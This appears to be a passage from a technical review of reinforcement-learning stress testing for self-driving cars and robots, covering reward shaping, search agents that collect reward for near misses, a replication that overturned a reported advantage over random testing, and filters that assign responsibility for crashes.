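Plan A produces the far more likely crash and ranks first until the tester adds the distance penalty, which reverses the order without changing either crash's own total. The effect disappears if the agent's random variation shrinks to zero as it settles on a plan, because the plan then always produces its crash. A potential that is zero at the end of every run avoids this flaw because it adds the same amount to every run, whether or not the run ends in a crash. But it preserves any flaw in the original reward. Even without a distance penalty, a large α favours crashes that the agent can reproduce reliably.

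### Shaped and unshaped rewards compared

Moss and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search with and without the closing-distance term in six driving scenarios. The search agent disturbed the sensor readings of the driver, which was the hand-written Intelligent Driver Model. Both versions ran 1,000 episodes for each of the same five random seeds.

In the table, "plain" means without the closing-distance term. Each hit rate comes with its standard deviation across seeds. The last two columns give the log-likelihood of the most likely collision found. This value can exceed zero because the disturbance model assigns probability densities.

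| Scenario | Hit rate, plain | Hit rate, shaped | First failure, plain | First failure, shaped | Best log-likelihood, plain | Best log-likelihood, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing intersection | 34.1% ± 24.1 | 34.1% ± 24.1 | 58.6 | 58.6 | −206.8 | −206.8 |
| Head-on turn | 17.0% ± 21.8 | 17.1% ± 21.7 | 35.2 | 35.2 | −32.6 | −32.6 |
| Left turn | 74.7% ± 4.3 | 74.9% ± 4.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 | −56.7 | −44.8 |
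| Highway stopping | 7.5% ± 13.2 | 8.6% ± 8.4 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Highway merging | 9.3% ± 16.3 | 10.1% ± 15.9 | 383.6 | 292.3 | −191.3 | −128.5 |
| Pedestrian crosswalk | 74.3% ± 4.4 | 69.7% ± 11.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Most of the changes are tiny, and nothing changed at the crossing intersection. In five of the six scenarios, the first failure came at the same average episode with and without shaping. The most encouraging result is that the shaped search found a more likely best collision in four scenarios, but these figures vary widely between seeds. At highway merging, for example, the standard deviation is about 181 without shaping and 191 with it. Because the two versions shared their seeds, a seed-by-seed comparison would be more informative than the averages, but Moss and colleagues publish only the averages. They call the results preliminary.

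The one gain in speed that looks clear, in highway merging, could easily be chance. The first failure came at episode 292.3 on average with shaping and 383.6 without, but the standard deviations are 171 and 242 episodes. An average of five whole numbers also cannot end in .3, so at least one seed must be missing from the shaped result, most likely because it found no collision in 1,000 episodes. The unshaped average is consistent with all five seeds. If that explanation is right, the shaped search was faster only when it succeeded, and it succeeded less often.

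The comparison is also weak evidence about shaping in general, because the plain reward already subtracted the final distance in every run without a collision. Over a whole run, the closing-distance term subtracts the final distance again and adds the constant d(s₀). The experiment therefore compared a penalty of one point per metre with a penalty of two points per metre plus the unintended penalty for distance at contact.

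The repaired formula would keep the most likely failure unchanged, but it would not help a tree search find that failure if the search simulates each run to its end. Such a search scores a disturbance by the total reward of the runs that follow it. If Φ is zero at the end of a run, shaping adds −Φ(s) to the total of every run that continues from a state s, whichever disturbance the search tries there. The disturbances therefore keep the same ranking, and the search selects the same ones as it would without shaping.

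### How much faster the agent learns

Potential-based shaping can help an agent that learns from individual steps, before it knows how a run will end. Many reinforcement learning methods learn this way, estimating the future reward from each state and correcting the estimate after every step. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) distinguishes how much shaping helps learning from whether it leaves the best policy unchanged, and notes that a badly chosen potential can slow learning by an arbitrarily large amount. The experiments that measured how shaping affects learning used grid worlds and other small problems, and none tested a driving policy.

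Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why even a perfect potential can fail to help. Shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ to the agent's initial estimates and then training on the original reward, so the result depends on those estimates. They gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the best potential available, the true future reward from each square under optimal play. With initial estimates of −1 or 1, the agent had not learned a stable route after 100,000 steps. With estimates of zero it learned quickly but settled slowly, and with 0.01 it learned and settled quickly.

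The reason is that under this potential the best move in any square earns zero and every other move earns less. If the agent's value estimates start at 1, each move it tries returns less than estimated, so it keeps trying others. If they start at −1, a mediocre move can return more than estimated, and the agent repeats it. Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of a run, which corrects for the mismatch between the starting estimates and the shaped rewards without changing which states score higher.

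Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials on a task where the agent had to cross a line of lava through a single gap while seeing only a small area around itself. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the shortest walkable path. They did ten training runs with each.

| Added reward | Average success rate during training | Runs that never learned | Early episodes that ended in lava |
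|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |

Both potentials left the best policy essentially unchanged, but only the shortest-path potential sped up learning. The difference between the straight-line potential and no shaping was within the margin of error. The straight-line potential draws the agent toward the lava, while the shortest-path potential leads it through the gap. A tester who shapes the reward with the distance between two vehicles takes a similar risk when a barrier separates them, because the quickest way to reduce that distance may lead to a place where no collision is possible.

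The lava deaths result from the rule that sets the potential to zero at final states. Distance potentials are negative everywhere else, so ending the run earns a positive shaping reward, even if the agent dies. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step toward the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole run, the shaping still adds the same total however the run ends, but an agent early in training responds to the immediate reward.

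The repaired closing-distance reward would have the same side effect. Moss and colleagues end a run when both vehicles leave the frame. If the vehicles are 60 metres apart at that point, the agent gets back about 60 in reward on the last step, so it may at first learn to drive them apart. Measuring the gap between the vehicles' bodies and leaving the potential in place for runs without a collision avoids this last-step reward. That may be the better repair for a stress test if α is large enough.

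Shaping can also make an easy task harder. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar replaced the lava with a wall and narrowed the agent's view, all ten runs without shaping learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did, and their agents moved in loops until time ran out. Adding a constant to the potential, as Müller and Kudenko propose, left two of ten runs stuck, and the cause remains unknown. Potential-based shaping still did far better than a bonus for progress with no penalty for retreat, which was the mistake in the bicycle experiment. None of the 20 runs with that bonus learned anything.

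Two other recent experiments give little reason to expect a reliable gain. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) took its potential from the known exact solution of a trading game. Across five matched pairs of training runs, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. In *RECREG* (2026), a study of agents that must obey safety rules, an automatically generated potential made one agent settle on a worse policy. Another agent became so cautious that it earned no reward.

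### Potentials that change and searches that stop early

The theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in current systems the guidance often changes during training, along with the agent. This matters for learned failure predictors such as Moss's. Moss added the predictor's output directly to the reward, so the theorem did not apply, but a tester could use the same output as a potential instead. Shaping would then preserve the ranking of failures, as long as the predictor stays frozen during the search it guides and its potential is zero at the end of each run.

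A predictor that keeps learning during the search needs more care. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) examined a published method that turns advice into a potential while the agent trains. Its inventors had claimed that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues proved this false and showed experimentally that bad advice could leave the agent with a worse policy. They derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative biases the agent's choices toward the advice at first and gradually removes the bias.

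Even a fixed potential with the right final value preserves only the optimum that learning would eventually reach, and testers often stop well before then. Moss and colleagues stopped after 1,000 episodes and kept every collision the search had found. The potential influences which disturbances a learning agent tries early, and so which collisions it finds first and how often it repeats them. Two searches with the same optimum can therefore give engineers different sets of crashes. Ranking the collected crashes by log-likelihood alone removes the bonus from the comparison, but it doesn't recover a more likely crash that the search never reached.

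## When the search settles for near misses

A reward for closeness at every step can add up to more than the bonus for a crash. The search agent then gets the most reward by staying close to the tested car without hitting it. Even if a crash is worth more, an agent that rarely causes one may not learn this. In both cases, the near-failure signal improves without the search finding more failures.

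### What a crash costs the search agent

Suppose the search agent controls a vehicle one metre from the tested car, with 100 steps left in the run. At each step it receives the inverse distance, which is 1 at this gap. A collision pays a bonus B and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the gap until the end is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 63.4.

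An immediate collision returns the bonus B, so shadowing the car returns more if B is below 63.4. The agent can also shadow the car for k steps and then hit it, which returns (1 − 0.99ᵏ)/0.01 + 0.99ᵏB.

| Plan | B = 10 | B = 80 | B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collide at once | 10 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Collide after 50 steps | 46 | 88 | 645 |
| Collide on the last step | 67 | 93 | 433 |
| Never collide | 63 | 63 | 63 |

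With a bonus of 80, colliding at once gives a higher return than never colliding, but waiting before colliding gives a higher return still. For a bonus of B, waiting one step changes the return from B to 1 + 0.99B, which is higher when B is below 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Without discounting, waiting increases the return however large the bonus is.

In this example, the best plan still ends in a crash for any bonus above 1 if the agent can be sure of hitting the car on the last step, but it can't be sure of that against a good driver. If an attempt succeeds 5% of the time and a failed attempt lets the car get away, an immediate attempt is better than shadowing only if the bonus exceeds 63.4/0.05, or about 1,270. The bonus has to be larger when the tested policy drives better.

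The settings in *Dynasto*, which tested two learned highway drivers, pass the simpler version of this check. A valid crash earns 30, the discount factor is 0.95 and a run lasts at most 40 steps. If both vehicles travel at 25 metres per second, five metres apart, the agent earns 0.5 per step, or 8.7 over a whole run after discounting. A certain crash is worth far more than shadowing, but an attempt with less than a 29% chance of success is worth less.

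Other bonuses have been designed less carefully. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a test of Baidu's partly learned Apollo system, the agent received the inverse of the time to collision at every step and 100 for a collision. The paper describes the figure of 100 as "chosen ineptly". The formula also doesn't distinguish between approaching and separating vehicles, so an agent could earn as much by speeding away from the car as by speeding toward it.

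If the agent is rewarded only for the closest approach of the run, a hundred steps at one metre earn 1 in total, so a crash earns more if its bonus is greater than 1. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) rewards the closest approach this way and gives earlier collisions a higher reward. Potential-based shaping also prevents the agent from gaining extra reward by lingering at a near miss.

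### An advantage that came from counting crashes differently

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2023), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, reported that reinforcement learning clearly outperformed random testing. They tested TransFuser, a learned policy that drives from camera images and laser scans, on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. The search agent controlled a vehicle in front, a pedestrian, the weather and the light, and tried to make TransFuser break six requirements, such as staying in its lane and not hitting the vehicle in front.

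The testing method MORLOT keeps a separate table of learned action values for each requirement. For most requirements, the reward at each step is the inverse of the distance to a violation, or 1,000,000 when a violation occurs. At every step, MORLOT follows the table for the requirement that had the highest reward at the previous step, among those not yet violated. It was run for ten four-hour sessions on each route. It caused collisions with the vehicle in front in all ten sessions on the straight road, all ten on the left turn and two on the right turn. Random testing caused no such collisions on any route.

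Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, with 20 four-hour sessions per method on each route. They found an initially undocumented setting in the published code that changed how the software detected violations. By default, random testing relied only on the distances the simulator reported. In many real collisions, the reported distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the software did not count them. MORLOT did not have this problem because its code set the distance to the violation threshold whenever a collision sensor fired.

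Giamattei and colleagues therefore ran random testing both ways. The table gives the average number of collisions with the vehicle in front per session.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, distances only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.40 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Left turn | 9.60 | 0.00 | 9.20 |
| Right turn | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The default setting reproduced the original result, but MORLOT's advantage disappeared with the sensors on. The pattern was the same for violations of all six requirements. On the left turn, MORLOT averaged 16.35 per session and random testing 15.35 with sensors, but only 5.50 without them. With the sensors on, MORLOT and random testing did not differ significantly on any route, either in how many requirements they broke or in how quickly.

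Giamattei and colleagues partly attribute MORLOT's weak performance to its table. The code described each situation by 19 continuous measurements, so the agent almost never met the same combination twice. The table grew by nearly one row per step, and the agent could seldom use what it had learned.

The closeness rewards caused a separate problem. None of the methods made TransFuser hit a fixed object such as a traffic sign, but the car regularly drove near such objects, so the reward for approaching them was among the highest. Once MORLOT had made the car violate the easy requirements, it spent the rest of its session trying to cause a collision with a fixed object and produced only near misses.

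### Closer on the left turn, with fewer crashes

Giamattei and colleagues then tested reinforcement learning in a more favorable setup. They kept the same reward but only one goal, a collision with the vehicle in front. They also replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values and can generalize between similar situations. They compared the network with the old table method and random testing, again in 20 four-hour sessions per route. All three methods used the sensors to detect collisions.

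| Route | Collisions, compared with random testing | Average distance to the tested car during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | About twice as many | About the same as with random testing |
| Left turn | Fewer | Fell |
| Right turn | About twice as many | Fell |

All three differences in collisions were statistically significant. For roughly the first 50 minutes, while the network was still choosing many of its actions at random, it did no better than random testing. It did better later, and on the straight road it matched random testing's total in less than half the session. The table method was indistinguishable from random testing throughout. On the right turn, the network found at most about two collisions per session, so "twice as many" refers to small numbers.

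The distance curve predicted the number of collisions on only one of the three routes, the right turn, where the distance fell and collisions rose. On the straight road, the network caused more collisions without getting closer on average. On the left turn, it got closer but caused fewer collisions than an agent that had learned nothing.

The paths of the vehicle in front explain most of this. TransFuser's one recurring weakness was that it failed to avoid a vehicle stopped partly in its lane. The network learned to steer its vehicle back toward the tested car, since this reduced the distance between them. On the straight road and the right-turn route, this manoeuvre ran the vehicle into roadside obstacles with its tail still in TransFuser's lane, and TransFuser hit it. On the left-turn route, an obstacle stood directly ahead of the starting point. Random actions tended to cancel each other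 out, so the vehicle usually went straight into that obstacle and blocked the lane. The network steered around the obstacle and so avoided the collision that would have led TransFuser to crash.

Discounting may partly explain why a collision bonus of 1,000,000 did not prevent this, even though Giamattei and colleagues put the closeness reward at no more than 100 per step. Ul Haq and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, and the closeness reward for the vehicle in front averaged about 12 per step in the replication. At that discount factor, earning 12 per step indefinitely is worth about 120, roughly the same as a bonus of 1,000,000 received 86 steps later. Runs could last up to 2,500 steps. If the deep Q-network used the same discount factor, a collision much more than 86 steps away was worth less than staying close.

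The agent also has to experience collisions before it can learn how much reward they bring. Giamattei and colleagues conclude that the network could not learn to weigh immediate reward against later reward within four hours. It is unclear whether a longer session would have fixed the problem on the left turn. They suggest replacing inverse distance with an estimated collision probability that accounts for speeds and positions. They also suggest holding each action for several steps, so that the agent can observe its effect, and describing positions relative to the tested car. They did not test any of these changes.

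### A pedestrian who steps in and out

The clearest example of an agent collecting reward for near misses comes from a test of a factory robot. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested the collision avoidance of a mobile robot that had a hand-designed controller. The search agent controlled a simulated worker's walking speed and direction. In some versions, the robot also had a laser scanner that triggered an emergency stop when someone came within 1.25 or 2 metres.

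The agent received a reward of between 100 and 200 for a collision, depending on the speeds. At every other step it received e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance in metres, but only while the robot was moving. Instead of causing a collision, the agent often learned to walk in front of the robot until the scanner stopped it, step out of the scanner's range so that the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out. Standing in front of a stopped robot earned nothing, which helps explain why the agent let it restart.

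Even the smallest collision reward equals about 270 steps spent one metre from a moving robot. But the agent could collect the closeness reward reliably, while it had to get past the safety system to cause a collision. Some simulations stalled completely. Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended a run if the worker stayed in the scanner's range too long without a collision. This reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

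They then changed the reward so that the agent received only the run's highest value, once, at the end. They found no further cases of the behaviour, and the same number of runs took between 19% and 61% less computing time. Searches with the new reward also found more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19 with the accumulated reward. This is good evidence that the accumulation caused the problem, although it comes from one robot and three random seeds per setting.

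*Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* (2020) describes a similar problem. An adversarial car and the driver it attacks each have their own reward, and the adversary's includes a term for closeness. Without three further terms, including a penalty for straying too far from its path, the adversary learned to circle in the road at top speed and block the other car's route.

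### Remedies in recent work

Wu and colleagues built a safeguard against parallel driving into their proximity reward. This is a sensible precaution, but they don't report an agent that exploited the reward, so the safeguard hasn't been shown to fix the problem. Their graded reward offers more protection. It is given only once per run and is highest for a crash that is the tested car's fault, so no matter how long an agent shadows the car, it can't get as much reward as it would from such a crash.

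A search can also get stuck without any accumulated reward. AV-Fuzzer, a genetic algorithm, scores scenarios by distance and repeatedly varies the best ones found so far to produce the next generation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, ran it against Apollo and found that most of its collisions over 100 consecutive search steps were of the same type. The algorithm kept varying a few similar scenarios that already brought the vehicles very close, and it discarded dangerous scenarios in which they were farther apart.

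Their remedy uses distance only in the second of two stages. The first stage looks for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within a short time of each other, and scores each scenario by the number of conflicts it contains. If another vehicle reaches a shared place long before or after the tested car, the search changes that vehicle's speed by one metre per second to bring the arrival times closer. The second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions, guided by distance. On straight roads this method found up to 12 types of collision in a single run, compared with 6 for AV-Fuzzer. Both methods restart from new random scenarios when the old ones become too similar, so restarts alone can't explain the gain.

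Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, instead try to detect when a search has stalled. A small language model writes the test scenarios, and a stronger one gives it advice when progress stops. The search is progressing if both the collision rate and the time to collision, measured over the last ten scenarios, have either reached a target or improved by a set amount since progress was last recorded. Their motivating example is a search that keeps producing the same near-collision, in which two vehicles squeeze the tested car and it brakes in time.

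Their results give little support to this remedy. The main experiments tested CARLA's built-in rule-based driver. At the higher of two speed settings, 90.8% of the scenarios written with advice ended in a collision, compared with 92.6% of those written without it. Ghazal and colleagues point out that scenarios with advice produced 77% of all collisions, but those scenarios also made up 78% of the total. The comparison is somewhat biased against the advice, because the system gives it only when the search is doing badly. The alarm was also too sensitive. It went off unless the time to collision reached 12 seconds or kept improving toward that target. Collisions took 17 to 19 seconds on average, so the stronger model was advising most of the time.

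### How to tell that a search has been misled

The tester can do some of the checking before the search starts, by calculating what an agent would earn from staying as close as the simulator allows for a whole run and comparing this with the collision bonus multiplied by a realistic chance of success. An enormous bonus is not a safe solution, as the left turn showed, and it can also make a neural network's value estimates unstable.

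During the search, the tester should plot the near-failure signal and the number of failures over the same periods. If the signal improves while failures stay flat or decline, the agent is probably collecting reward for near misses. An average over all routes can hide this pattern, so each scenario needs its own plot. In the experiment by Giamattei and colleagues, a combined plot would have mixed the right turn, where getting closer led to crashes, with the left turn, where it did not.

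A good signal for one driver can also be a poor one for another. Wu and colleagues tested a rule-based driver and a learned driver in traffic that followed the same rule-based model. Time to collision fell below three seconds in 6.3% of runs for the rule-based driver and 14.1% for the learned one, but they were at fault for crashes in similar shares of runs, 2.3% and 2.1%. A tester who looked only at close calls would have judged the learned driver far more dangerous.

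Random testing is the most useful baseline, provided that the same code detects failures for both methods. The safest way to ensure this is to save every run and apply one detector to all the recordings afterwards. A baseline that finds no failures is suspect, especially when the search finds them in every session. Both methods should get the same amount of simulated time rather than the same number of runs, because a crash ends a run early and shadowing prolongs it.

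The baseline must be fair in other ways too. Huck and colleagues noticed that their random worker often walked into walls, so they restricted it to steps that avoided fixed obstacles. When single actions have tiny effects, as in the TransFuser experiments, random choices mostly cancel out, so a random agent that holds each action for about a second would be a stronger baseline.

Wu and colleagues compared their trained scene generator with repeated sampling from an untrained one, which needed about eight times as many samples to match it. But they had instructed only the trained generator to give the tested car a long way to travel. For the same pair of policies, that instruction alone raised the share of runs with a close call from 2.2% to 5.9%, and training raised it further to 10.0%. Nearly half of the gain in close calls therefore came from the instruction. The factor of eight also leaves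 out the simulations used for training.

Finally, someone has to watch the runs, and the most informative are those with a high total reward but no failure, because an agent that exploits the reward will produce many of them. Video makes it easy to spot circling, driving alongside and stepping back and forth, which don't show up in an average distance. Runs that keep reaching the time limit are another warning sign, and in the robot study the stalled simulations revealed the problem. The tester should watch a new sample after every change to the reward or the stopping rules, since a partial fix, like the first one Huck and colleagues tried, can leave the behaviour in place.

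## How the reward decides which kinds of failure are found

A search can cause many genuine crashes and still show engineers only a few of the ways a driving policy fails. This is partly because the search targets the single most likely failure, so an agent that reached the optimum would cause the same crash in every run. In practice, the agent tends to settle on whichever crash it learns to cause first. Each success makes the same disturbances more probable in later runs, so the agent gathers more experience of that crash and less of every other kind. The agent is much more likely to start with a crash it can approach in small steps, each earning slightly more reward, than with one that needs an unusual combination of events.

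A distance signal favors collisions that the other road user causes, because the agent controls the pedestrian directly but influences the car only through the car's reactions. If the pedestrian turns toward the car, the distance shrinks at the next step. To make the car drive into the pedestrian, the agent may have to distort several sensor readings in a row, and this may not reduce the distance until late in the run. The bias grows as the driver improves, because when a car stops reliably, only the pedestrian's movement can close the remaining gap.

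### Twenty-five versions of one failure

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the skew in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, using the hand-written Intelligent Driver Model. In their scenario, two cars approach a crosswalk, one behind the other, while a pedestrian steps out from each side. They ran Monte Carlo tree search once with the ordinary reward, including the penalty on final distance, and once with a bonus for failures that differed from earlier ones. Each run returned the 25 failures with the highest total reward.

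| Kind of failure | Ordinary reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian moves too close to the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car gets too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

In every failure found with the ordinary reward, the lead car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then ran toward the car. No change to the driver would prevent these failures. The ten new failures found with the bonus are more useful because they involve weak braking or following too closely.

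To calculate the bonus, Corso and colleagues divide each path into n segments and replace each segment with its average position. The dissimilarity of two paths is the average distance between matching positions:

D = (1/n) × (|c₁ − c₁′| + |c₂ − c₂′| + … + |cₙ − cₙ′|),

where c₁ to cₙ are the positions on one path and c₁′ to cₙ′ those on the other. If n is 3 and the matching positions are 0, 1 and 5 metres apart, D is 2 metres. A new failure earns the average of its D values against the best failures found so far, multiplied by a weight that the tester chooses.

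A bonus for trajectories unlike those already found compares where the vehicles and pedestrians went, not why the driving policy failed. It treats two identical rear-end crashes 20 metres apart on the same road as very different, and it cannot distinguish a missed detection from a late reaction if both produce the same path. The bonus also changes the ranking of failures, so an unusual failure can outrank a more likely one. Potential-based shaping does not prevent this, because the bonus depends on what the search has already found.

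The 25 failures are the top of a ranked list rather than a random sample, so the counts may leave out other kinds that the ordinary search found but ranked lower. Corso and colleagues also give only one set of counts for each reward. Their failures include near approaches, because they define a failure as the lead car and a pedestrian being less than half a metre apart either along the road or across it. Read literally, this definition would include a pedestrian directly ahead of the car at any distance. *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2019), which also uses a crosswalk, likewise reports that the ordinary search converges on similar failures and that a modified reward makes them more varied.

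### Deciding who is responsible

In their other experiment, Corso and colleagues wanted collisions in which the car had behaved badly. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules under which no collisions would occur if everyone followed them. When two road users move in the same direction, the one behind must keep a distance of at least

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

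or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the road user behind and v₂ the speed of the one ahead. The response time is ρ, and a is the greatest acceleration allowed during it. The one behind must then brake at b or harder, and B is the hardest braking possible for the one ahead.

Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero and both braking values to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. For a car travelling at 11.2 metres per second, the safe distance to a pedestrian who is not moving along the road is then 9.1 metres. A response time of half a second would raise this to 15.7 metres. By a similar formula, the safe sideways distance is about one metre if the pedestrian walks toward the car's path at one metre per second.

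A situation is dangerous only when the forward and sideways distances are both too short, and the car's duty depends on which one became too short last. If a pedestrian is already in the lane when the car comes within 9.1 metres, the car must brake at the required rate. If the pedestrian steps in when the car is only 5 metres away, the car only has to avoid moving sideways toward the pedestrian, because it could no longer stop in time.

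The improper-response fraction is the share of time steps at which the car breaks these rules. Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if this fraction exceeded a chosen threshold. They also replaced the penalty on final distance with a term based on the fraction, on the assumption that runs with more improper driving are more likely to end in a collision. (The printed formula subtracts this term, which would penalize the agent for provoking bad driving. The stated assumption calls for a plus sign.)

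One search agent trained with the ordinary reward and another with the RSS reward, again against the hand-written driver but with a single pedestrian. Each agent was then sampled for 1,000 runs. In the most common type of collision found with the ordinary reward, the car was blameless. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car, which had already slowed down. Every collision found with the RSS reward included some improper driving, which in most cases took up more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

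The fraction of improper steps is a crude measure of fault because it depends on the length of the run. Ten improper steps make up 25% of a 40-step run but only 10% of a 100-step run, even if the mistake is identical.

### A new signal, a bonus and a new definition of failure

These experiments make three changes that are easy to confuse. A near-failure signal changes how the agent searches for failures. A diversity bonus discourages it from returning to failures it has already found. A responsibility rule in the failure set changes what counts as a failure, and therefore the quantity the tester measures.

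Suppose 1,000 runs contain 200 collisions, and the tested car is responsible for 50 of them. The search hit rate is 20% if every collision counts as a failure and 5% if only those 50 do. The failure probability in ordinary driving also depends on the definition. A tester who switches from the broader definition to the narrower one between two versions of a driver could mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

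The RSS experiment changed both the failure set and the reward signal, so either change could account for the more useful collisions. To separate their effects, a tester could apply the RSS definition of failure to the collisions from both searches, then train a third agent with that definition and the old distance penalty.

### Recent ways to keep failures avoidable

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, look for situations that a car could physically escape but that the tested driver does not. At each step, they compare the gap between the two vehicles with the distance needed to brake, both along the road and across it, and give credit for room that the car could gain by swerving. If x and y are the remaining shortfalls as shares of the distances needed, the feasibility score is

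σ = 1 − √(x² + y²).

A situation counts as escapable if σ is zero or more. When σ falls below a chosen margin at the current step or the next, the update trains the agent only to raise σ. Otherwise, it trains the agent only to raise the estimated risk of a crash. This rule keeps many harmless moments from making up for a few impossible ones, which could happen if σ were averaged over a whole run. The score is still a rule of thumb, because a car that is short by half on both axes scores 0.29 and passes as able to escape.

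The margin strongly affects how many crashes remain. Ruan and colleagues report that, for some of the scenarios, 37.6% of training runs ended in a collision when the margin was below 0.1, 7.0% when it was between 0.3 and 0.35, and none when it was 0.35.

The search still favours closeness. Ruan and colleagues estimate the risk with a neural network and add the inverse of the distance between the vehicles to its output. Because the output can't be negative, two vehicles two metres apart receive a risk of at least 0.5, whatever the network has learned.

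Three drivers trained by reinforcement learning collided in 89.3% of replays of the scenarios, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier method. The drivers were weak and received only four numbers about their situation. The scenarios were also the ten most dangerous from 3,000 training episodes on each route, so 89.3% is the collision rate for the search's best results.

*Dynasto* bases the reward for a crash on the other vehicle's behaviour instead of the tested car's chances of escape. Its search agent receives the large bonus only if the other vehicle did not cut in with too little room, brake in front of the tested car with too little room, or accelerate behind the tested car in the same lane. If the other vehicle did any of these, the crash is invalid, and the agent receives a small penalty for any safe distance that the other vehicle failed to keep.

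This agent found more valid failures in two learned highway drivers than an agent rewarded for every collision did. The comparison partly favours it, because the same rules defined its reward and determined which failures counted as valid. A further search kept the recorded actions but varied the starting positions, lanes and speeds. It found about 60% to 70% more valid failures with the same total number of test runs. This suggests that a search with a narrow set of starting conditions can miss failures even when the reward is sensible.

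Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. They keep the attacking vehicle's path fixed and rerun the tested car along its recorded path, but let a reference driver slow the tested car. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute the crash to the tested driver, a learned planner.

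They examined 408 collisions with three reference drivers.

| Reference driver | Collisions attributed to the tested driver |
|---|---|
| Model from a United Nations regulation (main reference) | 88.7% |
| Japanese careful-driver model | 79.7% |
| RSS | 97.1% |
| All three agree | 73.8% |

With the main reference, three earlier methods scored between 7.3% and 44.8%, although the 44.8% is based on only about 29 collisions. The search agent is rewarded during training for closing in on the tested car and for hitting it. The reference drivers are not part of this reward and are used only to sort the collisions afterwards. Much of the high share probably comes from how the attacking vehicle moves. When Xiao and colleagues gave it a simpler model of motion, its movements became much less realistic and the share fell to 45.2%.

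Replaying a fixed attack also makes a crash easier to avoid. The search agent chose the attacker's path in response to the tested car, but during the replay the attacker can't respond when the car slows down. The result therefore shows that braking would have avoided a crash in that particular manoeuvre, but an attacker that could adjust its path might still have caused one.

Ghazal and colleagues apply a simpler test after the search, calling a collision avoidable if, at any moment in its last two seconds, the car had five metres of free space to the side or enough clear road to stop. They chose these thresholds themselves and describe the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault. For CARLA's built-in rule-based driver, 39.8% of collisions counted as avoidable under one speed policy and 80.3% under another.

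### What a filter can hide

Every such filter contains its own model of good driving, so it discards any real failure that doesn't count as one under that model. The models differ even on basic quantities such as stopping distance. The table shows the stopping distance each model implies for a car travelling at 15 metres per second, excluding fixed safety margins and the time brakes take to build up force.

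| Filter | Hardest braking (m/s²) | Response time | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 3.0 | None | 37.5 m |
| Xiao and colleagues, main reference | 6.0 | 0.75 s | 30.0 m |
| *Dynasto* | 5.0 | 0.2 s | 25.5 m |
| Ghazal and colleagues | 6.5 | None | 17.3 m |
| Corso and colleagues | 6.9 | None | 16.4 m |

Under the assumptions of Corso and colleagues and of Ghazal and colleagues, the car can stop for a stationary obstacle that appears 20 metres ahead, but under those of the other three it can't. Ruan and colleagues also give credit for swerving, but their braking limit of 3.0 is low for an emergency and could lead their search to avoid situations that a competent driver would survive.

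The rules in *Dynasto* can also hide failures because, as written, they disqualify a crash if the other vehicle broke a rule at any time before it. Suppose the other vehicle brakes too sharply, the tested car recovers, and three seconds later the tested car changes lanes and hits the other vehicle. The tested car is at fault, but the crash is disqualified because of the earlier braking.

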